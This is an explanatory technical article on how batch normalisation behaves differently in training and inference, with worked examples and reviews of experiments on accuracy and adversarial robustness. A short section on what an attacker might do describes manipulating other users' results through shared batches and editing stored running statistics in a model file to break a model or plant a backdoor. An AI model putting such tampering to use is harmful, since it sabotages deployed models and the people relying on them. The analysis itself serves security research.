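# Batch normalisation's mismatch between training and inference, and its security consequences

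## How batch normalisation computes differently in training and in use

Batch normalisation is a step inside a neural network that rescales the network's intermediate values to have a mean near zero and a variance near one. It is standard in convolutional networks, which classify images and find objects in them. During training, the step calculates the mean and variance from the group of examples the network is processing. Once the network is in use, the step normally takes them from stored averages instead, so the network computes a different function with the same weights.

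### Channels, batches and the reason for normalising

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. In a convolutional network, a layer slides small filters over the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers measuring how strongly a pattern appears at each position. A channel is the part of the layer that corresponds to one filter. One channel might respond to vertical edges and another to patches of green.

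At each training step, the training program runs a small batch of examples, perhaps 32 images, through the network, measures the error with a loss function and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. A batch gives a steadier estimate of that direction than a single example would, and parallel hardware processes it efficiently. A normalisation layer sits between the ordinary layers and rescales the numbers in each channel.

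Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the method to reduce what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the output of the layers below it, and that output keeps changing because those layers are learning too. In a deep network, small changes in the lower layers grow as they pass through the higher ones. Batch normalisation was meant to reduce this shift by holding the mean and variance of each layer's inputs steady. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their baseline network took 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. With batch normalisation it took 13.3 million, and with a learning rate five times higher and some other changes as well, it took 2.1 million.

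Later experiments cast doubt on internal covariate shift as the explanation for why the method works, and researchers still disagree about the reason. It spread anyway because of its practical benefit. In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, a review of the method's pitfalls, Wu and Johnson (2021) found batch normalisation in nearly all leading convolutional designs since its invention.

### The two formulas

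Take a single channel, and let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the values in it across a batch $B$. During training the layer computes

$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\mu_B)^2,$$

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\hat{x}_i+\beta.$$

The mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ are the batch statistics. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero in a channel that hardly varies. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned along with the weights, one pair per channel. The layer includes them because forcing every channel to mean zero and variance one might remove something the network needs. If $\gamma$ equalled the channel's standard deviation and $\beta$ its mean, the layer would output the original values.

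In a convolutional layer, batch normalisation averages over positions as well as images, so that the layer treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. With 32 images and 7 by 7 feature maps, each mean and variance comes from 1,568 numbers.

Ioffe and Szegedy did not want batch statistics in a finished network. At inference, the stage at which a trained model does its work, they wanted the output to depend on the input alone. So the layer switches to

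$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\mu_{\text{run}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ are stored estimates for the training data as a whole. These are the running statistics, which many papers call population statistics.

The original recipe obtained them after training had finished, by averaging the batch statistics over many training batches and multiplying the variance by $m/(m-1)$, since small samples understate variance. Ioffe and Szegedy mentioned a moving average as a way to track accuracy while training was still going on, and that shortcut became the default in software libraries. After every training batch the layer updates

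$$\mu_{\text{run}} \leftarrow \lambda\,\mu_{\text{run}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_B, \qquad \sigma_{\text{run}}^2 \leftarrow \lambda\,\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_B^2.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the momentum, and a higher value gives earlier batches more weight in the average. Keras and PyTorch, two widely used libraries, define momentum differently. Keras' *BatchNormalization layer* documentation lists a default of 0.99, so each new batch contributes 1% to the average. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* has a default of 0.1, but this is the weight of the new batch, so it corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.9. Copying the setting from one library to the other therefore gives a very different average. Both libraries start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and after 100 batches at the Keras default, these initial values still have 37% of the weight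 in the estimate.

Each library has a switch between the two formulas. Training mode uses batch statistics and inference mode uses running statistics. PyTorch also has an option to keep no running statistics, in which case the layer uses batch statistics even at inference.

Using the running statistics in training too would remove the difference, but Ioffe and Szegedy found in early experiments that the model blows up when the normalisation happens outside the gradient calculation. Suppose a layer adds a bias $b$ to its output, the normalisation subtracts the mean, and the gradient is calculated as if that mean were fixed. If the gradient indicates that a larger $b$ would lower the loss, the training step raises $b$. The mean then rises by the same amount and cancels the change, so the loss stays the same, the next gradient points the same way, and $b$ grows without limit. Batch statistics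 avoid this because the gradient calculation includes the effect of $b$ on the mean.

### One channel by hand

Suppose a channel holds one number per example, and a batch of four gives the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average to a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. Suppose also that the running mean is 4 and the running variance is 4, so the stored standard deviation is 2. With $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\epsilon$ left out, the two modes give:

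| Value in the channel | Training mode (mean 5, variance 5) | Inference mode (mean 4, variance 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.34 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −0.45 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.34 | 2.0 |

In inference mode, the 8 is normalised to a value about 1.5 times as large as in training. The next layer learned its weights from numbers like those in the middle column but now receives the ones on the right. It could not have received the 2.0 during training, because none of $m$ numbers can lie more than $\sqrt{m-1}$ standard deviations from their mean, and for a batch of four that limit is 1.73.

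An exact relation connects the columns. Ioffe (2017), in *Batch Renormalization*, returned to the mismatch two years after helping to invent the method and wrote it as

$$\frac{x_i-\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}} = \frac{x_i-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}\cdot r + d, \qquad r=\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}, \quad d=\frac{\mu_B-\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}.$$

Here $r$ is 1.12 and $d$ is 0.5, so 1.34 × 1.12 + 0.5 = 2.0. The modes agree exactly when $r=1$ and $d=0$. Ioffe's remedy, Batch Renormalization, applies this correction during training so that later layers learn from the values they will receive at inference. It treats $r$ and $d$ as constants when computing the gradient.

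Inference mode is much simpler than training mode. The stored numbers are fixed, so the formula for this channel reduces to the straight line $y = 0.5x - 2$, which applies to every value whatever else is in the batch. The network's output for one input does not depend on the other inputs processed with it, a property called batch isolation.

In training mode, a value's normalised result depends on the rest of its batch. If the 8 is batched with 10, 12 and 14 instead, the batch mean is 11, the variance is still 5, and the 8 becomes −1.34 rather than +1.34. In inference mode, it becomes 2.0 in both batches. Many networks follow normalisation with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, so in training mode the same value would pass through in the first batch and become zero in the second. Since this happens in every normalisation layer, each of the network's outputs depends on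 the whole batch. Wu and Johnson consider batch statistics at inference often not a legitimate choice, even where they improve accuracy, because the model no longer makes an independent prediction for each input.

### Where the mismatch comes from

According to Wu and Johnson, the two modes give nearly the same results when batches are of a reasonable and constant size and drawn at random from one dataset, the model has converged, and the test data resemble the training data. Departures from these conditions produce a mismatch in three ways, all of which can occur in the same network at once.

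**Noise from small batches.** A mean taken over $m$ independent values typically differs from the true mean by about $1/\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations, which is 0.5 for a batch of 4 and 0.18 for a batch of 32. Convolutional layers have more values to average, but neighbouring positions in an image are similar, so they reduce the error less than the same number of independent values would. If a channel has only two values, training mode turns them into +1 and −1 however far apart they are, because each value strongly affects the statistics used to normalise it. Inference mode does not do this. Ioffe adds that the inaccuracies compound with depth.

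The relevant batch size here is the normalisation batch size, the number of examples used to compute one set of batch statistics, which can be far smaller than the batch used for a weight update. In one of Wu and Johnson's experiments, each update used 8,192 images spread over 256 graphics processors, but each processor normalised its own 32 separately. Even perfect running statistics would not remove this kind of mismatch, because the later layers would still learn from jittering values in training and receive steady ones in use. But Ioffe and Szegedy found that the jitter helped their networks generalise to new images, much as deliberately added noise does.

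**Stale or poorly estimated running statistics.** The stored statistics can be wrong because every weight update changes the values that flow through the network, while the moving average still contains statistics from earlier weights. Suppose the true mean of the channel above moves from 4 to 5 and stays there. The running mean needs about 22 batches to close 90% of the gap at PyTorch's default setting, and about 230 at Keras's. Giving recent batches more weight shortens the lag but makes the estimate noisier, because it then depends on only a handful of batches. When Wu and Johnson plotted a channel of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, the moving average early in training often fell outside the range of batch means that the current weights produced.

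Stale statistics are the easiest of the three problems to repair. Recalibration keeps the trained network's weights fixed, runs many training images through it and averages the resulting statistics to replace the old running ones. The 2015 paper prescribed nearly the same procedure. Often there is little to repair. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, note that batch and running statistics usually converge by the end of ordinary training, although the variances of some channels had not converged in networks they trained to resist attack.

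**Inputs in use that differ from the training data.** Running statistics can fit the training data and still be wrong for data that arrive later. According to the Keras documentation, the layer normalises properly at inference only if it has trained on data with statistics similar to those of the inference data. If fog halves every value a camera produces in the example channel, 2, 4, 6, 8 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Inference mode then outputs 0 for the top value instead of 2.0. Training mode computes a new mean of 2.5 and a new variance of 1.25, so it returns the same four outputs as it did before the fog.

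Test-time adaptation is attractive because of that cancellation. It adjusts a deployed model to the unlabelled inputs it receives, often by using their batch statistics. However, obtaining the cancellation means losing batch isolation.

The difference can also come from how the training batches were composed. Ioffe describes batches of 32 images made from 16 labels with two images each, which suits methods for learning similarity. Because the examples in a batch interact at every normalisation layer, a network can adapt to this pairing and then do worse on a single image that isn't paired with another of the same label.

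### What an attacker might do with it

The mismatch can reduce a network's accuracy without making the network easier to fool, so a loss of accuracy is not necessarily a security weakness. Measuring how easily a network can be fooled requires the terms used to describe attacks.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a neural network could misclassify an image after a hardly perceptible change, which they found by searching for whatever increased the network's error. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Batch normalisation was introduced more than a year after the 2013 discovery, so its mismatch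 between training and inference cannot be what makes adversarial examples possible, though it might make them easier to find.

The usual way to search for them is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. The attacker first fixes a set $S$ of permitted changes, for instance every change that moves no pixel by more than a set amount. The attack then repeats one step:

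$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which each pixel should move to increase the loss $L$ of a network with weights $\theta$ on the true label $y$. The attack moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the permitted set if it falls outside. Adversarial training includes such examples in the training data, so the network learns weights that keep the loss low even under the strongest attack within $S$.

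Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, scored 46% against their strongest attack. Such a figure means little unless the attack is named, because a high score may only show that the attack was weak. Xie and Yuille trained one network that kept 38.1% accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack but only 2.1% against a 2,000-step one.

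A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients. In practice, the attacker also has the running statistics, which PyTorch saves with the weights. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses a stricter definition that also requires knowledge of the training data, and describes white-box tests as a way to probe a system against the worst case. NIST also classifies attackers by what they control, which helps here because the two modes of batch normalisation expose different things to different people.

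An attacker who controls only their own input to a network in inference mode could plausibly exploit statistics that are fixed but wrong. The slope of the straight line is $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\epsilon}$, so a stored variance that is too small magnifies every change to the input. With the running variance of 4 from the example, a change of 0.1 comes out as 0.05. With a running variance of 0.04, it would come out as 0.5. But a stored variance that is too large dampens the change, so we cannot tell from the algebra alone whether the mismatch helps the attacker. Finding out requires experiments that change the statistics, leave the weights alone and measure robust accuracy.

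Using statistics computed from the live batch avoids the wrong stored numbers but gives an attacker a new way to interfere. In the earlier example, the value 8 went from +1.34 to −1.34 only because the other values in its batch changed. Somebody who can submit inputs to a shared service might therefore change the result for another person's unaltered image in the same batch. An ordinary test of robust accuracy alters only the image being classified, so it would miss this attack.

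Running statistics are ordinary entries in a model file, so an attacker with write access can edit them. Raising the running mean in the example from 4 to 8 changes the output for the value 8 from 2.0 to 0, without changing any weight. An attacker might use such edits to wreck a model or to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. Someone with read access might also learn facts about the training data, since the statistics are averages over it.

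## Measurements of the mismatch when nobody is attacking

The most direct way to measure the mismatch is to run a trained network on the same images in training mode and in inference mode and compare the scores. Only the normalisation statistics differ between the two runs, so any difference in the scores comes from them. The difference is usually small for ordinary image classifiers, but in some object detectors, microscopy models and compressed networks it is large enough to ruin the results, and the cause varies among them.

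### Averages that lag behind the network

At a momentum of 0.9, a running average needs about 22 updates to absorb most of a change. The harm from this lag depends on how fast the network is changing. Wu and Johnson trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 8,192 images per update instead of the usual 256. They raised the learning rate 32-fold to match, and the averages had 32 times fewer updates in which to adjust. After 30 of the 100 passes through the data, the network misclassified 52.8% of the validation images, which were kept out of training. Recomputing the statistics from a thousand or more images, with the weights fixed, reduced the error to 39.4%.

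About 13 percentage points of the apparent error came from stale running averages, but this figure should be treated with some caution because the error measured with running averages fluctuated widely during training. By the end of training, the two error rates were almost equal, at 24.0% and 23.7%.

Most supervised training can tolerate the lag because the running statistics don't affect the weight updates and only need to be accurate once training is over. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *CaRe-BN* that the lag is more harmful in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from the results of its own actions. The agent chooses those actions in inference mode during training, so inaccurate statistics lead to bad actions, which then become training data. Xu and colleagues worked with spiking networks, which pass on brief pulses instead of continuous values and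 depend heavily on normalisation. They estimated the stored statistics more accurately without changing the inference formula, and performance on control tasks and Atari games improved by up to 22.6%.

*Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) reports that the earlier image generator BigGAN produced much better images with recomputed statistics, while the newer model did not strictly need a separate recomputing step. But the run without that step reset the old statistics and gathered new ones as it generated images, so it doesn't show that using the old statistics is harmless.

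### Batch sizes from 2 to 1,024

Small batches cause a mismatch even when the running statistics are accurate. To measure it, Wu and Johnson trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with normalisation batch sizes from 2 to 1,024, always using 1,024 images per weight update. They recomputed the running statistics after training so that lag in those statistics would not affect the comparison, and then plotted three error curves.

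One curve shows the error on training images when the network uses batch statistics, exactly as it did during training, and so measures how well the network fitted its data. The error rises steadily as the normalisation batch shrinks, because each image's values then depend heavily on the few randomly chosen other images in its batch. Wu and Johnson call this training noise.

Another curve shows the error on validation images, again with batch statistics. Only the images differ between the two curves, so the distance between them is the generalisation gap, the usual loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data. This gap narrows as the batches get smaller, probably because noise makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images.

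The last curve is for the same validation images as the second and differs only in its use of running statistics, so the gap between the two curves is the mismatch.

At a normalisation batch size of 2, the mismatch causes most of the extra error. A network trained this way had an error of 35.5% with ordinary running averages, against about 23.5% for one trained with batches of 32. Wu and Johnson attribute 3.5 points of that difference to inaccurate averages and 6.5 to the remaining mismatch. With batch statistics at inference, the network trained on batches of 2 was less than 3 points worse than one trained on batches of regular size, so its weights were fairly good.

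With larger batches the order of the curves reverses, and running statistics give a lower validation error than batch statistics. The best results came at normalisation batch sizes between 32 and 128. Wu and Johnson explain that a small inconsistency acts as regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Another, simpler reason may be that batch statistics add some randomness to every prediction and running statistics remove it.

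### Noise and self-dependency

Kosson, Fan and Jaggi (2024), in *Ghost Noise for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate two effects of small batches. The first, which they call ghost noise, is the variation in an example's normalised value caused by the other examples in its batch. The second, which they call self-dependency, arises because each example contributes to the mean and variance used to normalise it. Self-dependency has no counterpart at inference, where the running statistics are the same for every input.

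For the mean, the size of the effect follows from a line of algebra. If $\bar{x}_{-i}$ is the average of the other $m-1$ values in the batch, then

$$x_i-\mu_B=\frac{m-1}{m}\left(x_i-\bar{x}_{-i}\right).$$

In the earlier batch of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the value 8 lies 4 above the average of the other three but only 3 above the batch mean, because it pulls the mean towards itself. It also raises the variance from 2.67 to 5. Training mode therefore turns the 8 into 1.34, whereas normalising it with the statistics of the other three values would give 2.45. Unlike inference mode, training mode shrinks unusual values in this way. The shift in the mean alone reduces the value's deviation by a quarter in a batch of 4 and by about 3% in a batch of 32.

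Kosson and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was 77.10% when they normalised the full batch of 256 together and 78.20% when they split it into groups of 16 and normalised each group separately. Removing self-dependency, by leaving each example out of its own statistics, gave 78.33%, as did an earlier method that instead corrects the statistics at inference. The gain of 0.13 points over the groups of 16 was much smaller than the variation between runs. Without self-dependency, nothing limits how large a normalised value can become, and training became unstable with groups smaller than 32.

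Adding the noise of small groups worked better than normalising within them. Kosson and colleagues normalised with the full batch, then shifted and scaled each example by amounts taken from a randomly drawn group of 16, and reached 78.84%. On ImageNet, normalising in groups of 16 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.43% to 76.90%, while adding the same noise to full-batch normalisation raised it to 77.62%.

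These results suggest that moderately small batches help because of the noise, and that the mismatch reduces this benefit. Wu and Johnson instead credit the noise and the mismatch together. The comparison is imperfect because the gradient calculation includes ordinary group statistics but not the added noise.

### Learning from the rest of the batch

Batch statistics carry information about the other examples in the batch, and training can produce weights that depend on this information if it helps to lower the loss. Wu and Johnson repeated Ioffe's experiment with paired images on ResNet-50. The network predicted well on validation images when they also arrived in matching pairs. It did badly with running statistics, and switching to batch statistics did not help when the batches were composed at random, because the network had come to rely on the pairs.

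The same thing happens by accident in Mask R-CNN, a two-stage object detector. The first stage proposes several hundred regions of an image that may contain an object, and the second, called the head, classifies and outlines each one. Wu and Johnson added batch normalisation to the head. With one image per processor, all the regions normalised together come from the same image, and neighbouring regions often show parts of the same object. The scores below are average precision for the predicted boxes, out of 100. Missed objects and false detections both lower the score.

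| How the head normalised regions in training | Statistics at inference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Regions from one image | Running | 30.7 |
| Regions from one image | Batch | 41.5 |
| Regions from two images | Running | 40.1 |
| Regions from two images | Batch | 41.3 |
| One image per processor, regions shuffled between processors | Running | 41.7 |
| Regions from all 16 images in the update | Running | 41.7 |
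| No normalisation in the head | None | 41.1 |

The first two rows use the same weights, so the 10.8-point difference between them comes from the choice of statistics alone. The shuffled row suggests that the cause was taking all the regions in a batch from the same photograph. Shuffling kept one image per processor but mixed regions from different photographs, and running statistics then worked as well as anything else in the table. Having too few values is very unlikely to be the cause, since each batch held hundreds of regions.

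Batch statistics are also easier to justify in the detector than in a classifier, because even a single photograph supplies hundreds of regions. The detector can normalise these together without its output depending on anyone else's image.

Contrastive learning gives a network an even stronger incentive to use the batch. It makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image, such as two different crops, and trains the network to match each copy with its partner among many alternatives. The aim is for the network to learn internal features that are useful for other tasks.

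In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) trained a network to match two copies of the same image, and found that batch normalisation interfered with the training. Matching accuracy quickly rose above 99.9%, but the features soon became worse at classifying ImageNet photographs. Each processor normalised its own share of the batch, and both copies of an image went to the same processor, while the non-matching images came from earlier batches. He and colleagues suggest that the batch statistics showed which group a copy had been processed with, so the network could find the matching copy without learning much about the picture.

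They shuffled one set of copies between processors so that partners no longer shared statistics, and the problem went away. A variant of the method that used stored partners from earlier batches had never had the problem, which fits the explanation. Other groups had the same problem. Wu and Johnson list one contrastive method that replaced batch normalisation and two, SimCLR and BYOL, that computed the statistics across all processors.

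### Statistics that describe the wrong data

The mismatch can also occur with large batches and up-to-date averages, if the running statistics cover a different mix of data from the one the layer normalised in training. RetinaNet, another object detector, applies a single head to five feature maps of each image, each at a different resolution. Batch normalisation in the head can treat the five maps separately or together. Wu and Johnson found that either choice scores 39.1 if training and inference use the same one.

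The most natural implementation breaks that condition. It runs the head on each map in turn, so each gets its own batch statistics, but the layer keeps only one set of running statistics for all five. The score falls to 34.1, compared with 38.7 for a head with no normalisation. The opposite mistake, training on the maps together and then using separate running statistics for each, gives a score of 2.1. This is probably because normalising the maps together preserves differences between them that the later layers learn to rely on, and separate statistics remove those differences.

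Microscopy has a related problem because the images are often too large to process whole. In *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025) trained networks to label every point in three-dimensional scans, one tile at a time. Each tile holds about seven million points, so values are plentiful, but they all come from one small part of the specimen, and one tile may be full of cells while the next is nearly empty.

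To measure the effect they compared the two modes' outputs on identical images:

$$\text{train/eval disparity} = 1-\text{Dice}(P_{\text{train}},P_{\text{eval}}).$$

Here $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{eval}}$ are the predictions in training mode and inference mode. The Dice score measures how much two labelled areas overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For scans of organoids, small lab-grown clusters of tissue, a standard convolutional network had a disparity of 0.48. This rose to 0.84 when the brightness of each tile was also rescaled separately.

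Measured against the correct labels, the network (without the separate rescaling) scored 0.75 on cell boundaries in training mode and 0.49 in inference mode. Inference mode did better on the matrix, the material between the cells and the background, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.61 in training mode. Buglakova and colleagues note that normalising each tile by itself works poorly for structures larger than a tile. If matrix fills the whole tile, subtracting the tile's own mean removes much of what distinguishes it. Training mode also left visible seams because neighbouring tiles had different statistics.

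A large disparity does not always mean a loss of accuracy. On scans of mouse embryos, the disparity between the two modes was 0.37, but their scores against the correct labels were within 0.01 of each other because they made different mistakes in about equal numbers.

Other layers that behave differently in training can distort the running statistics too. Dropout, a common form of regularisation, sets each value to zero with probability $p$ during training and divides the survivors by $q=1-p$ to keep the average unchanged. It is off at inference. If a batch normalisation layer comes after it, the stored mean is correct but the stored variance is too large. *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models* (2026) gives the value towards which it tends:

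$$\sigma^2_{\text{run}} \rightarrow \frac{\sigma^2+p\mu^2}{q},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance without dropout. With a mean of 4, a variance of 4 and a dropout rate of 10%, the stored variance is about 6.2, so every normalised value at inference is about 20% too small. More training does not help, because the average is converging on the wrong number.

### Training Inference Discrepancy

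Batch normalisation is standard in image networks but works poorly in many Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. These usually have layer normalisation, which computes a mean and variance from the values within each example and so does the same thing in training and in use. Wang, Wu and Huang (2022), in *Understanding the Failure of Batch Normalization for Transformers in NLP*, asked whether the mismatch explains the difference. To measure it, they defined Training Inference Discrepancy, or TID:

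$$\text{Mean TID}=\mathbb{E}_B\,\frac{\lVert\mu_B-\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2},\qquad \text{Variance TID}=\mathbb{E}_B\,\frac{\lVert\sigma_B-\sigma\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}.$$

Each symbol now stands for a list with one entry per channel. Double bars denote the list's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and $\mathbb{E}_B$ means an average over batches. Variance TID compares standard deviations, despite its name. For a single channel, the two quantities are the average absolute values of $d$ and $r-1$ from Ioffe's relation, so the earlier batch, with $d=0.5$ and $r=1.12$, would contribute 50% and 12%.

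Wang and colleagues obtained $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by running the training data through the network with its weights fixed, then measured the batches in a second pass. TID therefore measures how much batches differ from the full training data, but not the error from an out-of-date running average.

At the end of training, mean TID averaged about 0.8% and variance TID about 0.9% across all the normalisation layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For a Transformer trained to translate German into English, the averages were 2.8% and 4.1%. The Transformer fitted its training data better with batch normalisation than with layer normalisation, but after seven or eight passes through the data it did worse on validation data. Its final BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations out of 100, was 34.0 with batch normalisation and 35.5 with layer normalisation. Wang and colleagues take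 this as evidence against an earlier explanation that fluctuating batch statistics make training itself unstable.

They then compared ten datasets. The table gives the TID of the last normalisation layer for six of them, in Transformers that normalise before each block's main computation.

| Dataset and task | Mean TID | Variance TID | Layer normalisation | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
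| WMT16, translation (BLEU) | 7.9% | 30.1% | 27.3 | 25.2 |
| IWSLT14, translation (BLEU) | 3.4% | 4.6% | 35.5 | 34.8 |
| CoNLL, finding names (F1 score) | 10.0% | 6.4% | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| Yelp, classifying reviews (accuracy) | 12.1% | 8.6% | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| IMDB, classifying reviews (accuracy) | 2.9% | 6.2% | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| WikiText-103, predicting text (perplexity, lower is better) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 24.6 | 17.8 |

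The extremes support the argument. Batch normalisation lost most on WMT16, where TID was highest, and did far better than layer normalisation on WikiText-103, where TID was low. Yelp does not fit, because it had the second-highest total in the table but no loss. Wang and colleagues also describe a steady relation across four datasets, one from each kind of task, but they chose IMDB to represent classification, and the relation would no longer be steady with Yelp in its place. The scores are also in different units, so a loss of 2 BLEU points cannot be compared directly with a loss of 1 F1 point.

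Comparisons within a single task are more informative. On German-to-English translation, the researchers replaced three to six of the layer normalisation layers with batch normalisation. As they replaced more layers, variance TID rose and the BLEU score fell. During training, batch normalisation began to fall behind at about the time TID began to rise.

Even so, this correlation doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the loss. Unusually varied text might raise TID and also make batch normalisation less suitable for other reasons, and replacing more layers changes more than TID. Training with a penalty on the mismatch comes closer to a causal test. In a Transformer that normalises after each block, the penalty recovered 1.5 of the 2.3 BLEU points lost on WMT16. But it also improved a language model without changing the last layer's TID, which stayed at 0.9% and 1.1%, so some of the benefit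 must come from something else.

Changing only the statistics gives firmer evidence. Biswas (2026) did this in *Input-Layer Starvation* with small networks that detect attacks in the traffic of household and industrial devices. To fit such a detector on cheap hardware, engineers prune it, setting most of its weights to zero, and then train the rest a little further. The first layer of the main detector had only 192 weights. Pruning left 38, and nearly half of the layer's filters lost all their input. After the further training, the running means of a few surviving channels were wrong by up to 0.8 standard deviations.

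The average F1 score over the 34 types of traffic fell from 0.542 to 0.271. Recomputing the stored statistics without changing any weights reduced the drop from 0.271 to 0.039. Recomputing them made no difference to detectors that Biswas had pruned without removing too much of the first layer. Training used batches of 4,096 records, so small batches did not cause the fault. TID would have missed it because TID does not examine the stored statistics. The repair recovered less in a different type of network and on a second dataset, so wrong statistics explained only part of the damage there.

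## Experiments that swap the statistics while a network is under attack

Wrong stored statistics caused most of the accuracy loss in the pruned detectors that Biswas studied, which were not under attack. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, proposed that adversarial examples exploit the same weakness. An attacker's changes to an image shift the values that enter each normalisation layer, so the running statistics, which come from clean images, no longer fit them. They hypothesised that this mismatch helps the attack succeed.

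One experiment replaced the running statistics with batch statistics from the attacked images and left the weights unchanged. Robust accuracy rose on all five datasets, in some cases to several times its original value. But two features of the experiment could also explain the increase. The attacker altered every image in the batch, which makes batch statistics look more protective than they would be in ordinary use, and the attack may have targeted the original network instead of the one with replaced statistics.

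### The original experiment

Awais and colleagues first checked whether an attack shifts the batch statistics. They attacked the CIFAR-10 validation images with PGD, ran them through ResNet20, a small image network, and compared each channel's batch statistics with its running statistics. The two differed, and each channel's difference tended to be similar across batches, which random variation between batches would not produce.

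Other researchers disagree about how large the shift is. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also describes shifted means and standard deviations in attacked images, while *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the gap between adversarial and clean samples is not very large. Whatever its size, the shift may not be the cause of the error. An attack that makes a network mistake a cat for a dog must change the network's internal values somewhere, and their averages may change as a side effect.

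Swapping the statistics was meant to settle this. The table gives accuracy as a percentage and the limit on the change to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Limit | Clean images, running statistics | Clean images, batch statistics | PGD, running statistics | PGD, batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 7.7 | 69.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 1.5 | 32.3 |
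| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 7.3 | 18.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 4.4 | 19.0 |

Four other attacks gave the same pattern. Under FGSM, which makes the whole permitted change in a single step, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 48.3% to 67.3%. The gain varied a lot between networks. Under PGD, it was 27 points for a 38-layer ResNet but only 4 for VGG16, an older design.

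Batch statistics made the network less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Awais and colleagues therefore expected robust accuracy to fall too, and took the increase they found as proof of their hypothesis. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that batch statistics simply make a better classifier. But PGD still reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 87.2% to 46.6% with batch statistics, so wrong running statistics could explain only part of the vulnerability.

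They also predicted that swapping would help less after adversarial training, because the running statistics would then reflect adversarial examples too. On CIFAR-10, the gain under PGD fell from 102% to 31%. But these are percentages of the starting accuracy, which adversarial training raises, so they exaggerate the difference. The ordinary network's 102% was a gain of 23.5 points. If the adversarially trained network started at 60%, for example, a 31% gain would still be about 19 points.

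*Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* (Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae, 2023), the journal version by the same three researchers, again concludes that the experiments confirm the hypothesis.

### Networks without running statistics

Awais and colleagues also ran a control, with less favourable results. If batch normalisation is vulnerable because of its running statistics, networks without them should be about as robust as a batch-normalised network after the swap. They trained three such networks on CIFAR-10: one with layer normalisation, one with no normalisation, and one with Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that a deep network can train without normalisation. The last row below comes from the swap experiment.

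| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, running statistics | 92.1 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| Layer normalisation | 89.4 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
| No normalisation | 82.9 | 29.0 | 28.5 |
| Fixup | 91.4 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Batch normalisation, batch statistics | 87.2 | 46.6 | 40.7 |

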